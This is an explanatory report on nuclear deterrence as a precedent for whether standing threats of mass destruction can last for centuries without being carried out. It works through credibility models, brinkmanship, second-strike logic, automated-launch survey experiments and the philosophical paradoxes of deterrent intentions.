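# Nuclear Deterrence as a Precedent for Standing Threats of Mass Destruction

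## The nuclear standoff and the question of standing threats

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack, or some other unwelcome act, by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States used two such weapons against Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. In those eight decades, governments have built tens of thousands of warheads and kept many ready to fire at one another. A *standing threat* is a threat that stays in force like this, to be carried out only if the other side crosses a stated or understood line. It becomes an *executed threat* when the threatener carries it out, by decision or by mistake.

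No other standing threats of mass destruction have lasted as long or as openly as nuclear ones. The nuclear record is therefore the obvious place to look for evidence on whether threats on this scale can stand for centuries without being carried out. It is harder to judge how much the record can show, and it helps to begin with how the standoff came about.

### How the standoff arose

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month, and was the only country able to threaten nuclear attack until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. That threat was limited because the early American stockpile was small and slow propeller aircraft had to carry each bomb to its target.

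Thermonuclear weapons made far larger explosions possible. They draw much of their energy from the fusion of hydrogen isotopes, which a smaller fission bomb sets off. The first full-scale American test, in November 1952, released about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage design in 1955. A few dozen such bombs could destroy a large country as a functioning society, which was not clearly true of the weapons of 1945.

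Intercontinental missiles then removed most of the warning before an attack, because they could cover in about half an hour a distance that took bombers many hours. From 1960, the US Navy also deployed missiles on submarines that an enemy could not reliably find. The Soviet force lagged well behind in the early 1960s, and historians still disagree about when the United States lost any realistic hope of disarming it. By the end of the decade, though, planners in both capitals had to assume that even after their heaviest possible attack, the other side could still destroy their country.

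Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and India, Pakistan and North Korea followed later. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts nine nuclear-armed states and estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, about 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States hold almost 86 percent of the total. The total is falling only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads, while military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year.

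New START, the last treaty that capped the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in 2010. It allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 long-range warheads on at most 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and to inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. Sobhan's *New START* (2026) reported that the treaty's expiry left the two countries without limits on their stockpiles for the first time in decades. The expiry also ended the official declarations that outsiders had used for their figures, so estimates like those of Kristensen and Korda now rest on less evidence.

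Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the numerical limits for one more year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no answer before the deadline. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, counts that as a rejection. The American government wants a new agreement that includes China, but China declines, saying its arsenal is far smaller.

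Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The full text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers them in two sentences at the very end, after United Nations reform, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court. The leaders repeated an old formula, that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to talk about ways of reducing nuclear risks. Kimball is unimpressed, and he has a point, since the same three countries endorsed that sentence with France and Britain in 2022, and the five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. As of December 2026 no negotiations on limits are under way, and a treaty on numbers is not what keeps the threats from being carried out.

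### Kinds of threat and kinds of strike

Three terms for threats recur in this report, and the differences between them matter. *Deterrence*, strictly, means threatening harm to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done. During the Cold War, the Western allies warned the Soviet Union that invading Western Europe could bring nuclear war, and the Soviet army could comply by staying where it was.

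*Compellence* means threatening harm to make someone do something, or undo what they have done. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped found the theory of nuclear strategy, coined the word. For example, in October 1962 John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it was installing in Cuba. To comply, Soviet leaders had to act publicly.

*Extortion* is compellence for gain, in which the threatener demands a concession in exchange for not making the target worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. A nuclear state would be committing extortion if it threatened to destroy the capital of a distant country, with which it had no quarrel, unless that country handed over a tenth of its yearly income. A seller who refuses to go below a certain price is only bargaining hard, because the refusal leaves the buyer no worse off than if the two had never met.

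The terms for nuclear strikes describe what a threatener can physically do. A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before that side can use them, such as a surprise salvo against every bomber base and missile silo. *Counterforce* is the broader practice of aiming at weapons and command systems instead of cities, regardless of who fires first. In 2025, the United States completed the first production unit of the B61-13, a new bomb for use against certain hardened and large-area military targets. Aiming it at a buried command post would be counterforce.

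A *second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. China, for example, is trying to strengthen its own. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 620 warheads, most of them stored apart from their launchers, where an attacker might destroy them before China could load them. They estimate that China may now have placed up to 34 warheads with operational forces. In their view, this step and an early-warning system still in development appear meant to make retaliation more certain.

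Two sides are in a state of *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD, when each has a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the other. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and the best possible surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. If the remaining 100 are enough to ruin the attacker, neither country can strike first and survive as a society. Nautilus' *Why Hasn’t the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* (2015) describes the Cold War standoff as a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory is a situation where no player gains by changing course alone. A country that attacked would have faced devastating retaliation, and one that disarmed too far would have lost its ability to retaliate.

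People also use "MAD" for a policy, which is easily confused with the condition. The condition holds whenever each side would have enough weapons left after an attack to destroy the other, whatever the two governments say, want or plan. The policy is a decision to accept that mutual vulnerability, or even to protect it. The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to officially adopting the policy in their 1972 treaty, which sharply limited defenses against ballistic missiles and so left each side open to the other's retaliation. But American war plans continued to aim large numbers of warheads at Soviet missiles and command posts throughout the Cold War, which suggests that the American government was not content with the balance. So the condition can persist between governments that would both like to escape it. If the condition, rather than the policy, kept the peace, a different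 set of rivals could not get the same result by adopting a doctrine. They would need arsenals, or something in place of arsenals, that put them in the same position.

### Why the record matters for the far future

The nuclear record is of interest beyond nuclear policy because of an argument about what happens when groups with very different values have to share the future. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make it in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. They start from the claim that only a narrow range of possible futures captures most of the achievable value, and they doubt that most people will come to agree on which ones. They place more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a world that is good by ordinary standards, while a small group wants as much total wellbeing as the universe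 can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get something very close to the best outcome by its own standards. They expect superintelligent AI to make such bargains easier, because it could make contracts iron-clad and simplify finding and negotiating deals.

They do not think trade always works so well, because two groups that each want as many resources as possible for their own highly particular purpose may have little to offer each other. But threats are the larger worry.

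In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can therefore commit herself to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he does not value. If he refuses and she follows through, the animals suffer, and if he complies, he loses what he could have done with the resources. Either way, Bob will probably regard the world as worse than it would have been without Alice, which is the distinguishing feature of extortion. Technology that lets Alice bind herself to a fair contract would presumably also let her bind herself to a threat, an awkward implication that the example leaves unstated.

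How much damage could this do? A footnote in the longer version of the essay from Forethought supplies some simple arithmetic. Let *t* be the share of all resources that goes into carrying out threats of the worst kind, let *w* be how heavily a unit of bad weighs against a unit of good, and suppose that everything else goes to the best possible use. As a fraction of the best achievable future, the value that remains is

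$$V = (1 - t) - w\,t.$$

If executed threats take up 1 percent of resources and bads weigh the same as goods, then *V* is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a loss of 2 percentage points. If bads weigh 100 times as much, *V* is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the future is worse than nothing. *V* is zero when *t* = 1/(1 + *w*), so the break-even share is just under 1 percent with a weight of 100 and one half with equal weights. Because the formula is linear, it also works for expected shares. A one-in-ten chance that a tenth of all resources goes into executed threats reduces expected *V* by the same amount as a certain 1 percent.

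The weight of 100 is an illustration, not an estimate, and a reader who thinks goods and bads count about equally can worry less about the problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why one might weigh bads more heavily. Some moral views hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Others hold that there is a limit to how good things can get but no comparable limit to how bad. It might also be true empirically that the same resources can produce far more misery than compensating good. They find that most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and they conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats even if this requires some sacrifice.

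Moorhouse and MacAskill make two further points that complicate the use of any historical precedent. First, threats can do great harm without being carried out. People with scruples may be less willing to threaten others, and they could lose most of their resources by repeatedly paying people without scruples, even if no threat were ever executed. Second, law may not solve the problem. Courts today punish threats of violence and many kinds of blackmail, but not every threat that destroys value. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure that rival groups would agree on a legal system that punished all such threats, or that it would last. They say they have not looked into threats in depth. Little public writing on the subject exists, partly because researchers fear that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

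They do not bring up nuclear weapons at this point, but their argument depends on how often parties carry out their threats. In the nuclear standoff, the threats were about as large as human beings could make them, and none has been carried out since 1945. Does that record support the hope that future groups would mostly not carry out value-destroying threats against each other? This involves three separate questions, and a confident answer to one would not settle the others.

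Nuclear threats may have gone unexecuted because of a stable mechanism, such as the equilibrium of mutual destruction, which would keep working as long as its parts did. Or the world may have been lucky. Dean Acheson, a former American secretary of state, attributed the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis to "plain dumb luck". The known near-misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear use if one or a few things had gone differently, give his view some support.

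Another question is how high the *yearly risk* is, meaning the probability that the threat is executed in a given year if it has not been executed before. This matters over long periods because even a real mechanism can fail occasionally. A constant yearly risk of one in a thousand would be hard to notice in a human lifetime, but it would make execution more likely than not within about 700 years.

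The remaining question is whether the conditions between nuclear states exist anywhere else. A government that launched a large nuclear attack on an equal could expect to lose its own country in return. In the example, Alice does not care what happens to the animals, and the story so far gives Bob no way to make her care.

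## How a threat too costly to carry out can still deter

A nuclear threat succeeds only if nobody has to carry it out. If the other side does what the threat was meant to prevent, retaliating would not restore whatever the threatener wanted to protect. It would kill a great many people, and an opponent with a second-strike capability would probably strike back. Anyone who foresees this has good reason to disbelieve the threat. Strategists and philosophers have been looking for the flaw in that reasoning since the 1950s and have proposed answers that vary greatly in quality.

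### The credibility puzzle

The reasoning can be modeled as a two-move game in which a challenger decides whether to cross the defender's line and, if it does, the defender decides whether to retaliate. A challenger that crosses gains *G* if the defender does nothing and loses *D* if the defender retaliates. The defender loses *L* from the crossing and a further *C* if it retaliates.

| What happens | Challenger | Defender |
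|---|---|---|
| The challenger holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger crosses, the defender does nothing | *G* | −*L* |
| The challenger crosses, the defender retaliates | −*D* | −*L* − *C* |

Game theorists solve such a game backwards from the last move. By then the defender has already lost *L*, and retaliating would only lose it *C* as well, so it does nothing. The challenger foresees this, compares *G* with zero, and crosses. *D* does not affect its choice, even if the defender builds ten times as many warheads, because the challenger expects none of them to be used. *Credibility*, the target's belief that the threatener would carry out the threat, is zero in this game, so the threat is useless.

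The cost *C* depends heavily on what the challenger has done. After an all-out attack the defender may have little left to lose and might retaliate out of rage alone, but if the challenger crosses the line only slightly, the defender still has everything to lose. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris, and such doubts were among his reasons for wanting a French arsenal. The psychologist David Barash, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, gives the cruder example of a police officer who threatens to blow up himself, a bank robber and the whole city unless the robber stops. The puzzle is therefore hardest for threats that protect allies or small pieces of territory, which NATO relied on in its plans for defending Western Europe.

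### How little credibility a large threat needs

The backward solution assumes that the challenger is certain the defender will do nothing. Suppose instead that the challenger puts the probability of retaliation at *p*. Crossing the line then has an expected value of

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,D,$$

while holding back is worth zero. The threat deters when crossing is worth less than zero, which rearranges to

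$$p > \frac{G}{G+D}.$$

If the loss from retaliation is only as large as the gain from the challenge, the challenger is deterred only if it thinks retaliation is more likely than not. If the loss is ten times the gain, a probability of about 9 percent is enough. If it is a thousand times the gain, about 0.1 percent is enough.

To risk its own cities for a border province, a government would therefore have to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the defender would back down. No intelligence service can be that sure of how a foreign leader will act in a crisis. The two-move game contains no error, but its conclusion depends on a certainty that real opponents rarely have, and a very slight doubt reverses that conclusion.

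*p* is the challenger's belief about what would happen after a crossing, not the yearly risk. A bluffing defender deters as well as a sincere one, as long as the challenger cannot tell the difference. A challenger who puts *p* at 5 percent does not cross, so nobody learns what the defender would have done. A threat could therefore in principle stand for a very long time without anyone carrying it out, and a long quiet period is weak evidence of whether the defender was serious.

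A larger threat can deter less well than a smaller one, because *p* may fall as *D* rises. Suppose a defender threatens to destroy the challenger's whole country, with *D* at 1,000 times *G*, and the challenger puts the chance that it would do so at one in 2,000. The threat fails. A threat to destroy some of the challenger's forces, with *D* at only 20 times *G*, would succeed if the challenger thought the chance of execution was at least 5 percent. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), argues along these lines that an adversary today might take threats against its cities for bluffs. He would rather aim at its military forces and leaders, and he accepts that this could make those leaders fear a surprise attack. Barash objects that designing weapons to be more usable does make them more usable. Raising the challenger's estimate of *p* by raising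 its true value also makes the defender more likely to carry out the threat if deterrence fails.

The inequality also assumes that the challenger can avoid the loss by holding back. Suppose there is some probability *q* that the disaster happens even if the challenger does not cross. Crossing then pays whenever

$$(1-p)\,G > (p-q)\,D.$$

If *p* and *q* are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the size of the disaster makes no difference. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds a similar cancellation in a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, in which a catastrophe hurts every competitor no matter who caused it. A defender therefore has to persuade the challenger both that it might strike after a crossing and that it will not strike otherwise. Schelling made the same point about an armed man who shouts "one more step and I shoot". The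 listener has no reason to stop if he expects the man to shoot anyway.

### Leaving something to chance

Something has to create even a 0.1 percent chance that the defender will carry out the threat. If the defender is rational and the challenger knows it, backward induction still puts that chance at zero. Schelling answered that a government that could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war could credibly threaten to start something that might turn into one. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Brinkmanship* means pressing an opponent in this way, by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

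In his illustration, as Barash retells it, two mountaineers quarrel while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. If one threatens to jump unless she gets her way, the other will not believe her, since the jump would kill them both. She can, however, move closer to the edge and start hopping about. She does not intend to fall, but a gust of wind or a loose stone might take them both over, and the danger grows the longer her companion refuses to give in. Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba created a similar risk without requiring him to decide on nuclear war, because it put American and Soviet vessels in each other's way, under captains whom neither government could supervise minute by minute.

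The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of the idea in the late 1980s. In these models the two sides take turns, and at each turn a side can give way or raise the risk of disaster. A side's resolve is the highest risk it would accept to prevail. In the simplest case, where one gamble settles the matter, the calculation behind the deterrence inequality also gives a side's resolve. A side with *G* at stake and *D* to lose will accept any risk up to *G*/(*G* + *D*).

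Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 units in a war, and that the disputed territory is worth 1 unit to the challenger and 5 to the defender. The challenger will accept a risk of war of up to about 0.1 percent, and the defender up to about 0.5 percent. If the defender now takes a step that creates a 0.2 percent risk of war unless the challenger withdraws, the challenger would face an expected loss of 2 units by staying to gain 1, so it should withdraw. The defender faces the same expected loss but is protecting 5 units, so its step is believable. Brinkmanship avoids the problem found by reasoning backward from the final choice, because neither side ever has to choose destruction.

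If both sides knew all these numbers, the challenger would never have started the crisis. Powell mainly studied what happens when they don't know them. Each side can hope the other is less resolved than it looks, and both may go on raising the risk for several rounds. The more resolved side does not always prevail. Sometimes the disaster happens even though every decision leading to it was reasonable at the time.

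Those risks add up. If each crisis independently carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war in thirty crises would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰). After 69 crises, a war would be more likely than not. The 1 percent is only illustrative, and at 0.1 percent the figure for thirty crises drops to about 3 percent. But the risk cannot be zero, because a challenger who knew it was zero would have no reason to give way. As Sagan puts it, the problem with a threat that leaves something to chance is that it leaves something to chance. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping that threats can stand for centuries, because brinkmanship makes a threat believable by ensuring that it occasionally comes close to being carried out.

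It is also unclear where the chance comes from, since missiles do not normally launch themselves the way a climber can slip. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) quotes the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott as saying that leaders must still make a conscious choice to use nuclear weapons unless a doomsday machine already exists. If so, the backward solution might apply again to that final choice. I think this is only partly right about crises, because the person who makes the choice may not be the one who started the crisis, and may not know what is going on.

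A submarine commander out of contact or a president looking at a false alarm might believe that the war had already begun and launch for what seemed to be good reasons. The challenger has to take that risk into account.

### Delegation and automation

A defender can make its commitment firmer by handing the decision to retaliate to someone or something else. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, lists three options: people with a known desire to punish the offense, machines that retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self, suitably altered. The first two are *commitment devices*, arrangements that prevent the threatener from backing down or penalize it for doing so. The standard comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer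 swerve, so the other has to, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

Governments can delegate launch authority to military officers, who may care less than their leaders about the consequences or may follow standing orders. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which it built late in the Cold War. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, the system was designed to presume the leaders were dead and pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

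Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the transfer of authority, but not the decision to launch. The official in the bunker would have faced much the same choice as the defender in the two-move game, with his government probably gone and nothing obvious to gain from retaliating. The Soviet government kept the system secret, and the outside world learned of it only after the Cold War, so Perimeter made retaliation more likely without making American leaders any more afraid of it. The title character of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it, and he is right about credibility. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system, meant to guarantee a counterstrike even if an American attack killed the leadership. It may still be active in some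 form.

A fully automatic system would be different because it would retaliate even if doing so were suicidal. But people would still have to build it and switch it on, and if they could still switch it off, a challenger might expect them to do so once the line had been crossed. Some governments have pledged not to automate the decision to launch, though Russia has not. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that the American defense authorization act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch.

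Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a threat more believable. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the arrangement.

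| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | each person saw one version | each person saw one version | each MP saw both versions |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher when automated | higher when automated | about 39 percent in both versions |
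| Willingness to cross the line | lower when automated | lower, but not statistically significant | about 9 points lower when automated |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. The description of the automated threat explicitly said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this wording might exaggerate the effect, so they dropped it in the second experiment. The automated threat was still more credible than the non-automated one.

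The MPs are the more interesting sample, since some of them might one day have a say in such a decision. They did not find the automated threat more credible, but they were less willing to defy it. According to the deterrence inequality, this should not happen, because nothing in the scenario changes the stakes and the MPs gave the same estimate of *p*. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that an unprecedented automated threat would give politicians a better excuse for backing down. Neither explanation has been tested. Their summary in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* combines the samples and describes automated threats as more credible without mentioning that the MPs disagreed.

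The results also show how far real judgments can be from the 0.1 percent threshold. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear use at 39 percent should hold back whenever the loss would be more than about 1.6 times the gain. Yet between 42 and 47 percent of the public in the first experiment supported crossing the line. Some of them probably thought Putin was bluffing. Others may have thought that abandoning a NATO ally would be nearly as bad as a limited nuclear strike, which would make *D* far less than 1,000 times *G*. They were also answering a questionnaire, so their choices put them in no danger. The scenario also assumes away the hardest part of using a commitment device, convincing the other side that it exists and is switched on.

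### Whether a rational defender can mean it

A defender without a machine or vengeful officers to carry out its threat might try simply resolving to retaliate. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it can be rational to form an intention that it would be irrational to fulfill.

Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would expose a bluff. The nation knows that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and it would have conclusive moral reasons not to do so. Kavka argues that forming the intention is right even though acting on it would be wrong. People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but this one has what he calls "autonomous effects" because it changes what the rival does, and if it works, the retaliation never happens. The argument holds for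 anyone who thinks preventing a catastrophe can justify a small risk of doing something terrible. Those who believe it is always wrong to intend a wrong act will reject it, and they then have to accept a greater risk of attack.

Kavka next claims that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate, however useful that intention would be. Intending to do something involves being disposed to do it because of the reasons for doing it, and this agent believes that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive. Kavka later illustrated this with a story about a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make the drinker painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not the person goes on to drink. By the afternoon there will be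 no reason to drink, and anybody who realizes this at midnight will find it hard to intend to. Kavka concludes that the good agent in the nuclear case ought to try to corrupt itself, for example through a re-education program that leaves it caring more about revenge than about innocent lives.

In a 1984 paper, David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox by accepting that a deterrent intention can be rational and concluding that acting on it must then be rational too. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument as saying that it is rational to form an intention if forming it best serves one's aims, and that acting on a rational intention is also rational. If that were correct, the backward solution would fail at its first step, because a rational defender would retaliate.

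In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis gave what seems to be the decisive reply. Forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. The reason for forming the intention was to prevent an attack. After the attack that reason is gone, and Gauthier's principle does not supply a new one.

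Gauthier later changed his mind about threats, though not about promises. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and will have no selfish reason to return the favor. If he decides each step on its own merits, he will not help, his neighbor will know it, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier argues that the farmer should compare whole courses of action instead, and that keeping a sincere assurance is rational because giving and keeping it is better for him than harvesting alone, and he cannot sincerely give it while planning to break it.

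The same reasoning does not justify carrying out a threat that has failed to deter. According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier now held that it is never rational to act on an intention if doing so leaves one worse off than never having formed it. The farmer who returns the favor passes this test because he still does better than he would have alone. A defender that retaliates after deterrence has failed does not pass, because it has suffered both the attack and the further harm of retaliating, and would have been better off if it had never made the threat.

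MacIntosh was not satisfied with either of Gauthier's theories. His earlier paper defends retaliation through a change in preferences. If a defender would do better by coming to want revenge, it can be rational to acquire that desire and then to satisfy it by retaliating. This is close to Kavka's self-corruption, without the moral disapproval. Lewis had already considered something similar in a footnote, where he replied that retaliation would then be rational only in a minimal sense, since it would satisfy one implanted desire that conflicts with nearly everything else the agent wants. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, raises the more basic doubt of whether a genuinely rational agent could have senseless and destructive revenge as an end at all. But even if both objections succeed, they show only that the altered defender would be irrational, and a challenger who knew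 about the change would still have to take the defender seriously.

Much of this dispute matters less for actual nuclear states than it seems to, because the paradox arises only if the challenger would see through a bluff, and Kavka admits that such cases are probably rare. If the challenger stands to lose 1,000 times what it could gain, a bluff can deter it even if it sees only a 0.1 percent chance that the threat is real. The dispute would matter more between parties that could reliably read each other's intentions, as some advanced AI systems might be able to.

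Lewis goes further and calls the paradox "completely bogus" as a description of American policy. A president who had just received reports of a large nuclear attack would not know how much of the country was left, how many weapons the enemy had kept back, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. He could never be certain, as the defender in the two-move game is, that retaliation would only make things worse. He might launch in the hope of saving something, and he might be right to. Lewis thinks that an intention to retaliate only when it would be right is frightening enough to deter anyone.

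This answer works well for an all-out attack, when the defender has little left to lose and very little idea of what is going on, but it is much weaker for a limited one. If a Soviet army had seized part of West Germany, an American president would have known that his own country was intact and that a nuclear exchange could destroy it. Lewis says that credibility is no problem as long as a government limits the scope of its nuclear threats, and thinks it probably would not be one even beyond prudent limits. De Gaulle was less confident, and in cases like the one that worried him, the defender's 0.1 percent has to come from the risk that events would get out of hand.

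## Second-strike capability and the incentive to wait

In the previous examples, the defender always had weapons left to retaliate with, and the only doubt was whether it would use them. An attacker with enough accurate missiles can try to destroy those weapons first, which raises doubt about whether the defender could retaliate, even if everyone expects it to try. The weapons that restrain the attacker are those that would still work after the worst attack it could make.

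In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggested that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. Either force leaves about 200 to strike back, although the 2,000 would also pose a far more frightening threat of a first strike. He compared nuclear weapons to the revolver of the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. If both gunfighters had been sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would have had much reason to draw first.

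### The prize that makes a first strike pay

Consider a government weighing a disarming attack on its rival. Attacking costs it *I* whatever happens, in forces used up, fallout and the hostility of other countries. With probability π the attack destroys everything that could hit back, and the government gains a prize *V*, such as control of a region that both sides want. With probability 1 − π the rival retaliates and does damage *D*. The attack has an expected value of

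$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I.$$

If the alternative is a peace worth zero, the attack breaks even when the prize is

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the break-even prize at an even chance of disarming the rival is 1,020, so the attacker would have to value the prize slightly more than avoiding its own destruction. At 90 percent the break-even prize is 122, and at 99 percent it is about 20. Retaliation would do the same damage in all three cases, but raising the chance of disarming the rival from 50 to 99 percent cuts the required prize by a factor of about fifty.

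When *I* is zero, this is the deterrence inequality with the chance that the defender can retaliate in place of the chance that it will. An attacker has to multiply the two chances. If the defender's weapons have a 10 percent chance of surviving and its leaders have a 10 percent chance of deciding to use them, the attacker faces a 1 percent chance of retaliation.

Even that may deter an attacker if the prize is modest. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an "optimistic" camp that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly for this reason. Tan's model of the AI race also has a prize, a cost and a ruin, but the loser cannot punish the winner with a second strike.

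### Fear of being struck first

Peace is worth zero in this calculation only if waiting is safe. Suppose the government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will attack if it waits, and that being struck first would cost it *B*. Waiting is then worth −*qB*. A government that wants nothing at all from a war, so that *V* is zero, does better by striking once

$$q > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{B}.$$

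Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, called this tipping point the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) defines it more generally as the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, with both losses measured relative to no war. If *B* is 1,000, like *D*, the critical risk is 51 percent when the chance of disarming the rival is 50 percent, 11 percent when that chance is 90 percent, and 2 percent when it is 99 percent. If disarming the rival is impossible, the formula gives 101 percent. No probability can be that high, so the government should wait even if it is certain that an attack is coming.

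A critical risk of 2 percent is very dangerous. Every warning system occasionally produces ambiguous signs, and Ellsberg pointed out that a government with a critical risk this low might reasonably attack because of them.

He also showed how a country could endanger itself by adding weapons. The United States was then placing medium-range missiles in Europe, at fixed sites with little protection. A surprise attack would probably destroy them, so they added little to American retaliation, but they could do great damage if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union therefore stood to lose more by waiting, which lowered its critical risk. The missiles probably also made Soviet leaders think an American attack was more likely. Missiles on submarines add to retaliation while creating much less pressure on the other side to strike first.

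A side that fears attack may strike first, which gives the other side reason to fear it. Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and asked whether it could lead two rational players to war.

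In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0. Each side also has a known probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through madness, misjudgment or accident. A player who chooses peace can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and one who chooses to attack can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Peace is the better choice exactly when

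$$P < 1 - h.$$

Schelling set *h* at one half. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, both can see that they are still better off not attacking, and the risk does not rise. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. So between players who calculate, fear does not build up gradually. It adds nothing to the original risk until that risk passes the limit, after which war is certain.

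Each side's fear increases the other's when it makes firing by mistake more likely. A nervous householder tightens his finger on the trigger, the burglar sees this and does the same, and both become more likely to shoot without deciding to. Governments can rationally do something similar by telling their warning crews to accept weaker evidence of an attack. They are then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to "retaliate" against a false alarm, which gives the other government a reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

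In a simplified version, each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1 percent plus *k* times the other side's chance. If *k* is 0.5, both chances settle at 2 percent, and if it is 0.9, both settle at 10 percent. If *k* is 1 or more, both keep rising. In Schelling's fuller model, the chances settle only if the two sides' reactions, multiplied together, come to less than one.

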